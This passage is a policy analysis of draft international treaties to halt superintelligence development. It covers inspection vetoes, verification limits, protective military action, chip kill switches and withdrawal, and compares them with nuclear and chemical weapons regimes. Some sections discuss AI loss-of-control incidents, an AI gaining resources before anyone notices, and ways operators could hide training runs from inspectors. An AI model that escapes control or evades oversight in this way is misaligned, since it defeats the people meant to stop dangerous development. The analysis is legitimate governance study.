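Under the September 2025 draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, an inspection requires a majority of the 15-member Executive Council, or eight votes at a full meeting. The United States, for example, could vote against an inspection of a site in Texas, but it would need other members to vote with it to block the inspection.

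Under the November draft, an inspection requires approval from both the United States and China. The draft does not bar council members from voting on inspections of their own territory, so either country could block an inspection there without breaking the agreement. Together, they could inspect any other member they both suspected. A third country could request an inspection in the United States or China but would have no vote on it.

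Both the state under inspection and the state that requested it must also accept the inspectors. The technical body helps keep lists of approved people, which should save time, but the draft does not require a state to accept anyone on them, so a state could reject one name after another. If the request came from the technical body's own analysis, there would be no requesting state, and the draft does not specify who would approve the inspectors instead.

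The state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These measures should be enough to catch a hidden data centre, since nobody can clear out thousands of chips unnoticed in a day. They are much less useful for catching a hidden training run, because an operator could switch the chips to permitted work within minutes and delete the evidence. On a large cluster, a run already under way might also finish before the inspectors arrived. If the suspect were the United States or China, it would have even more warning, because it would take part in the council's discussion.

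The November draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each state, unless the council agrees by consensus to change the number. The limit protects governments from harassment and from inspections used to steal secrets. But if one of a country's 200 suspicious sites were a hidden data centre, 20 random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. Good intelligence would improve the odds. Checking every aluminium smelter, as the drafters suggest, could use up the whole allowance in a country with many of them.

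A simple change would bar a council member from voting on inspections of its own territory. On a council of two, the other member could then order an inspection alone. The annual limit would prevent abuse, and both countries would have the same power over each other. The draft would also need to require states to choose inspectors from the approved lists, or the suspected country could still delay an inspection.

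### Can separate checks make up for the veto?

The drafters respond to the veto problem by saying that the United States and China would each run their own verification, using the technical body's full records and their own intelligence. Neither country needs the other's permission to study satellite images, recruit informants or analyse chip sales. Inspectors also don't need the council's approval for each visit to a declared facility, so a veto on challenge inspections would mostly protect undeclared sites.

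For the largest secret data centres, separate verification probably makes up for the veto. If China built one with 50,000 chips, American intelligence would have a good chance of finding it, and its size and power supply would be strong evidence even without a visit.

A site with 1,000 chips is harder to verify than a larger one. The United States might hear from an informant that a building near Chengdu contained a cluster, but the building's power use would not confirm this, and China could refuse an inspection. Inspections would be most valuable where states cannot gather intelligence on their rivals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may include work inside military facilities.

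Even good intelligence may not convince other countries. Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it harder to check a national intelligence agency's findings, and an agency may refuse to reveal its sources. If the United States and China accused each other of cheating, the Netherlands would have to decide whom to believe without receiving the technical body's full records.

Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear inspections, other states can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. The November draft makes that inference harder by giving the United States and China a legal right to refuse an inspection. Either country could say it was protecting military secrets, and might be telling the truth. The draft could require a member that blocked an inspection to offer other proof of compliance within a few days, such as sensor readings or a visit by inspectors from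 a neutral country.

### Verification in the other proposals

Miotti's compute cap treaty relies on self-reporting. Each state must tell "relevant international authorities" how many large concentrations of advanced hardware it has and where they are. The treaty does not say how large a concentration must be or set a deadline. States also recognise that the system must be able to detect secret facilities, and they promise to negotiate a protocol for visits by independent evaluators. Until they finished that protocol, other countries could check a government's report only against their own intelligence.

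The definition of advanced hardware is also too broad. It covers powerful chips that can be used to build a system above 10²¹ FLOP, which a good gaming computer might be able to do in a few months. The reference to large concentrations presumably excludes such machines, but the definition would need a number to make that clear.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have states examine customs and financial records, require companies to report chip sales, look for data centres remotely, and carry out routine or challenge inspections. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power each customer used. The proposal does not specify who would approve a challenge inspection or how quickly a state would have to admit inspectors.

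Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible kind of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into chips. The most feasible methods show where chips are but not what they are being used for. This would be a particular problem for their treaty because it has no ceiling on training, so inspectors would have to pick out one paused run among many legal ones that looked just like it.

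Reports from cloud companies could help verify a halt. If a developer kept using 20,000 chips after it was supposed to have paused, its cloud provider would notice. But some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

### How feasible verification is

Researchers are cautiously optimistic about verification, but most of their work concerns easier problems than the one posed by the MIRI drafts. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: features built into chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering.

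Using several methods would help a great deal if they were independent. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 98% of violations, and the three that rely on people would catch 88%. Those three may be the only ones available at first, since Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A government that could keep its staff silent might defeat all three human methods at once, so their true figure would be lower.

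The study also covers only violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI drafts. The study's conclusions therefore don't show that inspectors could enforce that ceiling, let alone the approval rule at 10²² FLOP. Baker and colleagues chose the larger scale partly because checking small clusters would be more intrusive and require more precise methods.

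*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify several possible agreements. According to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, it makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions hold up in difficult conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal system would show one country that another was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe. That is a demanding standard for the November draft, under which two rival governments see developers' declared runs.

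*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a global chip register and controls on chip production and export. It does not assume that the technology, institutions or political will already exist. According to the paper, regulatory proposals often use 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a threshold for large clusters. That is about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the limit in the November draft. Inspectors could easily find a cluster of that size, but it could reach MIRI's ceiling in under three hours.

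These studies are not fully independent of each other or of the drafts. Scher co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to PauseAI, take most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI. Overlap is unsurprising in such a small field, but it means the studies provide less separate support than their number suggests.

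Work in 2026 has continued to focus on developing verification tools. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton) reports that on 28 July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development. Their request suggests that they consider the existing tools inadequate. The same essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he would prefer slower progress but that an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to achieve. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) presents verification technology as the solution, because it would let the US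 and China slow down without relying on trust alone.

Sources also disagree about how long verification could last. Baker and colleagues think states probably cannot prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely, because chips become faster and more common while algorithms improve. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced models while societies prepare defences. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and relies on restricting algorithm and chip research to make that possible. If those restrictions failed and algorithms improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year, and for single chips after three years.

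## Carrying out a halt and dealing with refusal

The two MIRI drafts, the compute cap treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty do not give any international body its own police, so the government of the country where the chips are located must make the company stop a training run. If that government refuses, the compute cap treaty offers little beyond negotiation and a report to the UN Security Council, while the MIRI drafts let any other member attack the data centre.

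### Making a company stop

Article IV of the compute cap treaty does the most to prepare governments to carry out a halt. Miotti would require emergency plans for both detecting and stopping dangerous development. A useful test might be to order a permitted training run to stop without warning and time how long the chips keep working. The treaty does not specify how often states must test their plans, and it does not require them to publish the results or let other countries watch, so a government could test its plan every year without anyone else knowing whether it worked.

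The plans must also cover models that already exist. Miotti's example is withdrawing access to a model's API, the connection through which outside software uses a model on its developer's servers. This would work unless people had already downloaded the model's parameters.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives states "ultimate responsibility" for pausing development and leaves the method to them. Cloud companies could do much of the enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which developers would need a licence for large training runs and cloud companies could refuse to serve anyone without one. A regulator could then stop a run by suspending the licence, at least if the developer rents its chips.

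Individual researchers might also refuse to stop. The MIRI drafts require penalties for banned research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that states could also treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The United States and China, which have the most AI researchers, do not belong to that court and would still have to rely on their own laws.

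### Hotlines and emergency planning

Besides the hotline for leaders, Miotti's treaty has a second one that civilian AI developers would have to use to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected violations. This makes sense because a developer will often be the first to know. The articles of the November 2025 MIRI draft do not set up a hotline, but an appendix recommends that the United States and China create one now, before any treaty exists. A hotline is more necessary under the MIRI draft than under Miotti's because, under the MIRI draft's rules, one government might sabotage another's data centre, and the target would have to work out within hours whether this was a limited action or the start of a war.

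Outside the treaty proposals, researchers have begun to study how governments would handle an AI emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Companies' safety frameworks differ in how they escalate a warning, and governments have no shared way of analysing one. The researchers recommend that developers adopt clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is a strong argument for stopping a suspicious run early.

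*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A treaty's power to halt training is useful mainly before either happens. For incidents in which control is impossible to regain, the paper recommends relying on resilience, meaning that societies should already have limited what an AI could attack.

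China and the United States have both done some relevant preparation. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, including a loss of control. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States still needs to prepare, even though the Trump administration prefers innovation to regulation. The research organisation RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior US officials advising on an AI crisis.

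Most of this work concerns a single country's response. An international halt would also need officials in Washington and Beijing to practise together, so that each side knew whom to call and how quickly the other could stop a training run. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that international organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. It suggests, for example, that the UN's technology office could develop a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. Such a protocol could speed up communication, but it could not force a government to stop a training run.

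### Switching chips off remotely

Article VII of the November draft would allow chips with a remote switch, so that the Executive Council could disable them "if compliance cannot be verified". The September draft does not mention this method. The council decides by consensus, so it could not switch off American or Chinese chips unless the government concerned agreed. The switch would mostly be useful against other countries, or against a company that defied its own government.

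The technology is also not ready, and secure mechanisms would take years to develop. Scher and colleagues hope that owners could then retrofit existing chips within another one or two years, if the chips were already being tracked. If a switch waits for a command, an owner could also try to block the command by disconnecting the chips from outside networks.

A better design would make chips stop unless they regularly received permission to continue. Scher and colleagues mention a similar idea for discouraging countries from leaving the agreement, in which new chips would have hardware locks that needed approval from several parties. Under such a licensing scheme, either superpower could shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew a licence, whereas the draft's remote switch would let either keep its own chips running by vetoing a shutdown.

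They also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Both governments would worry that the other might use its switch in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, or that a hacker might gain control of one. The main text of the draft includes neither option.

### When a government refuses

Suppose the technical body orders a company in Brazil to pause a training run, and the Brazilian government lets the run continue. Under Article XI of the November draft, any other party could raise a concern with Brazil and notify the Director-General and the Executive Council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If its answer did not settle the matter, the party that raised the concern could ask the council to intervene.

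The drafters based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They acknowledge that even five days may be too long. At the chip speed they assume, ten thousand H100s could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before the deadline to acknowledge a complaint, and about four times that amount in five days. The council has no deadline for reaching a finding, although the drafters hope the process will be fast enough that states wait for a ruling before using force.

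If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for coercive measures up to military force. A state that had to give up 100,000 H100s would lose hardware worth about $3 billion at the drafters' 2025 price. The council can only "call for" sanctions, so each government would still decide whether to impose them.

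Brazil might argue that it had not violated anything, because the draft lets the technical body order a pause but doesn't expressly require states to carry it out. The United States and China could together reject this argument. But if the run were in China, a finding of violation would almost certainly need China's own consent. The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions without defining the word, so the United States could claim that a finding only reacts to a violation and doesn't need consensus. That reading seems strained, because requiring a country to surrender its chips is a highly proactive step.

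| | September 2025 MIRI draft | November 2025 MIRI draft | Compute cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a complaint | Five days | Five days | No deadline |
| Who can find a violation | Majority of the council | United States and China together | No body named |
| Penalties | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, protective actions | The same | None |
| Force by a single state | Allowed as a last resort | Allowed as a last resort | Not mentioned |
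| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 12 months | Six months |
| Large chip clusters of a state that leaves | Removed or disabled | Removed or disabled | Kept |

The September draft has the same timetable and penalties, but a majority of its council can find a violation, so China could be outvoted. Under Miotti's treaty, states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a state that refused to stop a run could keep negotiating until the run was finished.

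Scholefield and colleagues do not propose penalties for a government that ignores the safety institutes. Their review also covers Bilge's treaty and *A Narrow Path*, but does not discuss what would happen under either if a state refused. The original article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, argues that once the most powerful countries have joined, they will have an interest in making sure nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere. This is probably true, but the proposal leaves open what they could lawfully do to stop it.

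### Trade and sanctions

Trade restrictions are the most obvious way to pressure a government without force. Under the November draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. They could sell other advanced chips to outsiders only with the technical body's authorisation. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, though the drafters note that members could ban this too. These restrictions would give a country a reason to join even if it did not fear superintelligence.

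Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Trager and others apply this idea to AI. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would be a condition of membership, unlike sanctions that a council calls for after a violation. The scheme would probably work best against countries that depend on foreign chips.

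Trade restrictions would be slower and less effective against the United States or China. China already has some ability to make AI chips, and other countries would be reluctant to cut off either economy. Sanctions also fail against governments that want a weapon badly enough. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

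### Protective actions

Article XII of the November draft covers cases where these measures fail or would take too long. Any party may take protective action if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage AI development with a cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy them by military force. The target can be another party or a country that never joined.

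The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, states must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and they may not use the action as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, the acting state must publish a statement of the action's targets, its purpose and the conditions for ending it.

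The council may recommend protective action, but a state can act without a vote or a recommendation. If American intelligence found a secret training run in China and China blocked both an inspection and a finding, the United States could decide by itself that the evidence was credible and attack the data centre. China could do the same to a data centre in Texas. The draft gives both countries a veto over most collective decisions, but not over an attack, which is the most drastic way to stop AI work.

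The threshold for protective action is also lower than it first appears. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a company that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would seem to meet that threshold. MIRI's estimates suggest such a run would cost around two million dollars. An airstrike would surely be disproportionate, but the acting state would be the first to judge whether it was. It would be safer to apply the presumption when the council considers penalties and to require actual evidence of a path to superintelligence before anyone uses force.

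The council reviews each action afterwards and can impose the same penalties as for any other violation if it finds the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Under the November draft, this review would probably not restrain the United States or China, because each could block a finding against itself. The two governments could, however, agree to punish another country, such as Japan, if it destroyed a data centre on weak evidence.

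*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains nearly the same article, but its review would be harder to evade. Its council decides by majority and must report on each action to the conference of all parties, so the United States could face an adverse finding even if it voted against it. The September text also requires an action to end once "AIAI" has verified that the threat is gone, but the treaty creates no body with that name. The name is presumably left over from an earlier version, and the November draft replaces it with "the coalition".

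Other parties promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate, but only if the action meets the article's requirements. A government whose data centre had just been attacked would probably say that the action did not meet them, and it would have to decide how to respond before anyone could settle the question.

### Whether self-defence covers an attack on a data centre

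The MIRI drafts base protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They add that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively. The Charter otherwise forbids states to use force against each other without Security Council authorisation.

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. On the strictest reading, an attack must already have started. Many governments and scholars also accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite the test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set after British forces destroyed the steamship *Caroline* in 1837. Under that test, the need to act must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. A UN panel on collective security accepted self-defence against imminent attacks in its 2004 report, *A More Secure World*,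 but concluded that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

Most protective actions would concern distant threats in this sense. A training run might produce a model that helps to build a later model that escapes control. A strike might take place when nobody had planned an attack or was capable of one. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would be used to make nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. The case for striking a data centre would be weaker than Israel's, because a nuclear weapon has an owner who might choose to use it.

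The drafters cite more recent cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they don't show that the law permits it. Reactions to such attacks have varied. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, although the rest may have stayed silent more for political reasons than legal ones.

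The best argument for the drafters' position is that nobody could defend themselves once a superintelligence existed. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, has proposed that states judging whether an attack is imminent should consider whether they will have another chance to act effectively. If the last such chance came during a training run, waiting would defeat the purpose of self-defence. But his principles concern armed attacks, and a company that accidentally loses control of its own model is not attacking anyone. The self-defence claim would be much stronger if a government were about to use a superintelligence as a weapon.

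A plea of necessity fits an accident better. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility sometimes excuse a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The excuse does not cover violations of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression. It might help a government that disabled chips with a cyberattack, but it is unlikely to justify bombing them.

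### Force against parties and outsiders

Countries that join the agreement might be consenting in advance to protective actions on their territory. A state can lawfully let another use force on its territory, as when it invites foreign troops to help fight an insurgency. There is also some precedent for giving this consent by treaty. The African Union's founding act allows the organisation to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But the union's assembly makes that decision, whereas Article XII leaves it to a single government.

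Such consent would probably not hold if the government objected at the time of the attack. It could argue that it had agreed only to justified actions and that this one was unjustified. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties when they conflict, so two states cannot create a new exception to its ban on force by agreeing to one.

The agreement has even less legal effect on countries that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. If India stayed out, it would have no duty to keep training runs below the ceiling, and members could not use the agreement to give themselves a right to bomb its data centres. The wording of Article XII also fits non-members badly, because it refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement, and a non-member cannot violate it. The phrase presumably covers activities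 that the agreement would forbid to a member.

The members could instead ask the Security Council for authority, since it can require action from every UN member and approve the use of force. A resolution would give protective actions a much firmer legal basis than Article 51 does. If the United States and China led the coalition, two of the five permanent members would already support the resolution, but Britain, France or Russia could still veto it. The members could seek the resolution when the agreement took effect, before there was a particular country to argue about.

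Without such a resolution, Article XII is better understood as a promise among members to tolerate certain attacks than as legal permission for them. Scher and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that no agreement can prevent a party from taking action it thinks its security requires.

### Deterrence and its dangers

Many arms control treaties leave protective actions out of the text. The drafters included them here because they think the threat of force is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone understands it. The threat is aimed especially at governments that expect superintelligence to benefit them and so would not be afraid to build it. Stating the threat in the text also let the drafters restrict how states may carry it out.

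Other parts of the November draft make the threat more credible. Large clusters would be housed in declared facilities, where they would be easier to watch and, if necessary, to destroy. The Executive Council may also limit global AI chip production each year, so that no country can stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence before others react. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a violation. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing useful AI services.

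Deterrence would be least reliable between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, and either might retaliate severely for an attack on its territory. If each knew that the other was afraid to strike, the threat would not deter much. The drafters would reply that a superintelligence is at least as dangerous as a nuclear war, so a government that believed this would accept the risk. But a government planning to build one would presumably not believe this, so it might underestimate the other side's willingness to strike.

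A government that discovered a rival's project could also decide to race instead of attacking it. Racing might look safer if the government doubted that sabotage would work and still had its own chips. The prospect of an attack might also encourage cheats to build smaller sites, scatter them or put them underground, which would make inspection harder. Since the draft does not require data centres to be far from cities, an attack could kill bystanders. The drafters think that states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage, which is plausible for a cyberattack or a cut power line but less so for an airstrike.

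Another danger is that a government will invent or exaggerate the evidence. A country that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could point to suspicious chips and claim that the details were too secret to publish. The draft forbids such pretexts, but other states can complain about them only after the attack. It would help to require the acting state to show its evidence to the technical body before it attacks, unless a dangerous run would finish before the body could respond. The body's opinion would not need to be binding, because an adverse one would still make it much harder for the acting government to defend its motives afterwards.

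### Leaving a treaty

A government that no longer wants to obey a halt could also withdraw from the treaty. Both MIRI drafts allow this if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests, wording from older arms control treaties. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with only 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that they found little precedent for such a strict requirement. If Taiwan had accepted the same terms, leaving would mean dismantling much of its most important industry. A country that left could still be a target of protective actions, but as a non-party it could dispute their legality on the same grounds as India.

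These terms make leaving so unattractive that a government might prefer to stay and cheat. A country that wants to leave to build more powerful AI also has little reason to destroy the chips it would need. It might announce its withdrawal, keep the chips and wait to see whether anyone attacked. The drafters suggest that members could reduce this risk by putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner's government left the treaty.

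The rule is especially awkward if the departing state is the United States or China. Under the November draft, the Executive Council must approve who takes control of the chips, and the departing government would still be on the council during the notice period. That government could reject every proposed custodian, so the only way to comply would be to destroy the chips. The draft also does not specify what would happen to a council designed for two governments after one left. Unless the remaining members amended the agreement, they might be unable to approve any new training run above 10²² FLOP without the departed country's inspectors.

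Miotti's treaty requires much less of a state that leaves. The state must give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events forced its decision, but it keeps its chips. The other members would have those six months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure. After leaving, the state could train a model above the treaty's ceiling without violating the treaty.

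## What the drafts take from existing institutions

Most of these powers have a model in an older treaty, and the drafters usually name it. In the November 2025 MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues add a note on precedent to almost every article. They warn that precedent shows states can agree to something similar, but doesn't show that it will work for AI. Scher had also told the audience in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* not to treat the proposal as normal just because parts of it had been tried. MIRI's May 2026 summary is less cautious, stating that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem".

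### The nuclear agency

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, contains the promises, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks whether states keep them. The IAEA's Board of Governors makes most of its important decisions. The Board has 35 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of five security agreements. The outgoing Board picks 13 for their nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22 for regional balance. Under the IAEA's Statute, each Board member has one vote, and a majority of those voting decides most questions. Two-thirds of the Board is a quorum, so at a meeting of 24 members, 13 votes are enough to decide most questions.

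The September 2025 MIRI draft takes its majority vote and two-thirds quorum from the rules of the IAEA Board of Governors, but its notes name the wrong source. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) attributes to "the NPT" both the Board and a rule giving seats to the most advanced country in each region. The NPT has no board of governors, and the rule is in Article VI of the IAEA Statute. The notes also quote this rule to support the draft's ten elected seats, although it applies to seats filled without an election.

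The IAEA's Board fills its reserved seats each year according to countries' technical ability. The September draft instead reserves seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If it used technical ability and counted chip production, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have strong claims to a seat and Russia a weak one. According to its notes, the NPT would probably have failed from the start without the five permanent members. However, France and China did not join until 1992. The NPT did need the United States and the Soviet Union, but that supports the November draft's council better than the September draft's.

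The IAEA's Board of Governors cannot order a nuclear plant to shut down. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, it can call on a state to correct a violation, cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied. It must also report the violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. A technical body that could stop a company's AI training run would therefore have a kind of power that the IAEA has never had.

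A national regulator is a closer model for a pause order. The MIRI draft cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, but the commission can also order a plant to shut down, as it did in 1987 after learning that operators at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty. However, the commission had the US government to enforce its order, and the plant was on US territory.

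The IAEA has sometimes acted very slowly, whereas a large AI training run could finish in little more than a day. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, but the IAEA's Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, before the Security Council could act on the finding. The MIRI drafters hope governments will wait for a ruling before using force, but this case suggests a ruling may not delay them for long.

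The September draft's notes also use the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites to argue that keeping AI chips in a few declared places makes cheating easier to stop. Under a 2015 deal, Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges, the machines that can enrich uranium, at only two sites, and both came under attack. A government deciding whether to sign might instead conclude that concentrating its chips would make them easier to attack. The November draft also argues for concentration but doesn't cite the Iranian example.

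The precedents for monitoring are stronger. The IAEA safeguards more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. States have accepted permanent surveillance equipment inside sensitive industrial sites.

Miotti's compute cap treaty takes more from the NPT's promises than from its procedures. Its Article IX, on ending an AI arms race, closely follows the NPT's promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. The nuclear powers made that promise more than fifty years ago and still have their weapons. Miotti's treaty uses the same formula for creating an agency and agreeing on inspections, and sets no deadline for either. The NPT did set deadlines for inspections, giving its first members 180 days to start negotiating with the IAEA and another 18 months to bring the resulting agreements into force. Many states were late, but the others could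 cite the deadline.

Until its members agreed on inspections, the compute cap treaty would rely on self-reporting, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while belonging to that convention, and that only defectors revealed the programme's scale. Members later tried to add a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. States that sign a treaty before agreeing on how to verify it may never reach an agreement on verification.

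### The US-Soviet commissions

Scher and colleagues write that the November draft's Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". That Board belongs to the IAEA, not the NPT, and has little in common with the Executive Council, which consists of two governments that must agree on everything. The sentence is probably left over from the September draft, like a later reference to an "International Superintelligence Agency" that the November draft no longer creates.

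The council is much closer to the commissions that the United States set up with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, under their nuclear treaties. START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, which took effect in 2011, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both countries had representatives on each commission, which decided by consensus. START I's commission met in private several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Scher and colleagues cite these treaties as a precedent for leaving verification to the parties, but do not mention the commissions.

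The two sides settled their disputes under START I, but the arrangement failed under New START. By January 2023 the commission had not met for more than a year and Russia had stopped allowing inspections. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to respect the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

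A crisis over Taiwan could do the same to a US-Chinese council. The standing limits would formally remain in force, as New START's did, but every decision that needs both governments would stall.

The commissions also had an easier job, since they mostly interpreted a treaty whose numbers did not need to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on sensitive exports, is a better test of how well consensus works when technology changes. All members must agree to any update of the control lists, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates since invading Ukraine. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and other members have responded by adopting controls outside it. The November draft would partly avoid this problem if ordinary changes made by its technical body take effect unless a government vetoes them.

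### Chemical weapons inspections

Both MIRI drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their challenge inspections. The convention's council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote, whereas the November MIRI draft requires consensus to start one.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 12 hours to block an inspection, which takes 31 votes. If it does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state under suspicion may vote. If the United States and China applied that rule to each other under the November draft, neither could vote, and the inspection would proceed. As written, the November draft allows the suspected government to refuse. The September draft, which leaves the decision to a majority, falls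 between the OPCW procedure and the November draft.

The MIRI drafts allow faster inspections than the convention does. Once the council approves an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Under the convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country, and an operator could make extensive changes to a computer in that time.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence, finding nothing, or provoking a request against themselves. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how it would work against a powerful country that wanted to obstruct it. The November draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, which is ambitious for a procedure that states have apparently never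 used.

The convention, from which the drafts also take their procedure for answering complaints, gives a dissatisfied state more options. The state can ask the council to pursue the question and, if that does not resolve the matter within 60 days, request a special session of all the members. In 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own, so a shorter deadline would not have produced a better answer.

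Syria shows why the wider membership can matter. It joined the convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. Russia protected it in the Security Council and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The next year the conference of the convention's members, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights. These votes got around Russia's veto, though they did not bring anyone to justice. The September draft has a similar conference, which the November draft drops.

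The September notes say the agency's three-part structure is modeled on the OPCW's, but the OPCW's council has no permanent members. It reserves some seats in each region for the countries with the most important chemical industries. Russia has lost its OPCW seat in an election, whereas under the September draft it would keep its seat regardless of its conduct.

### The Security Council without its veto

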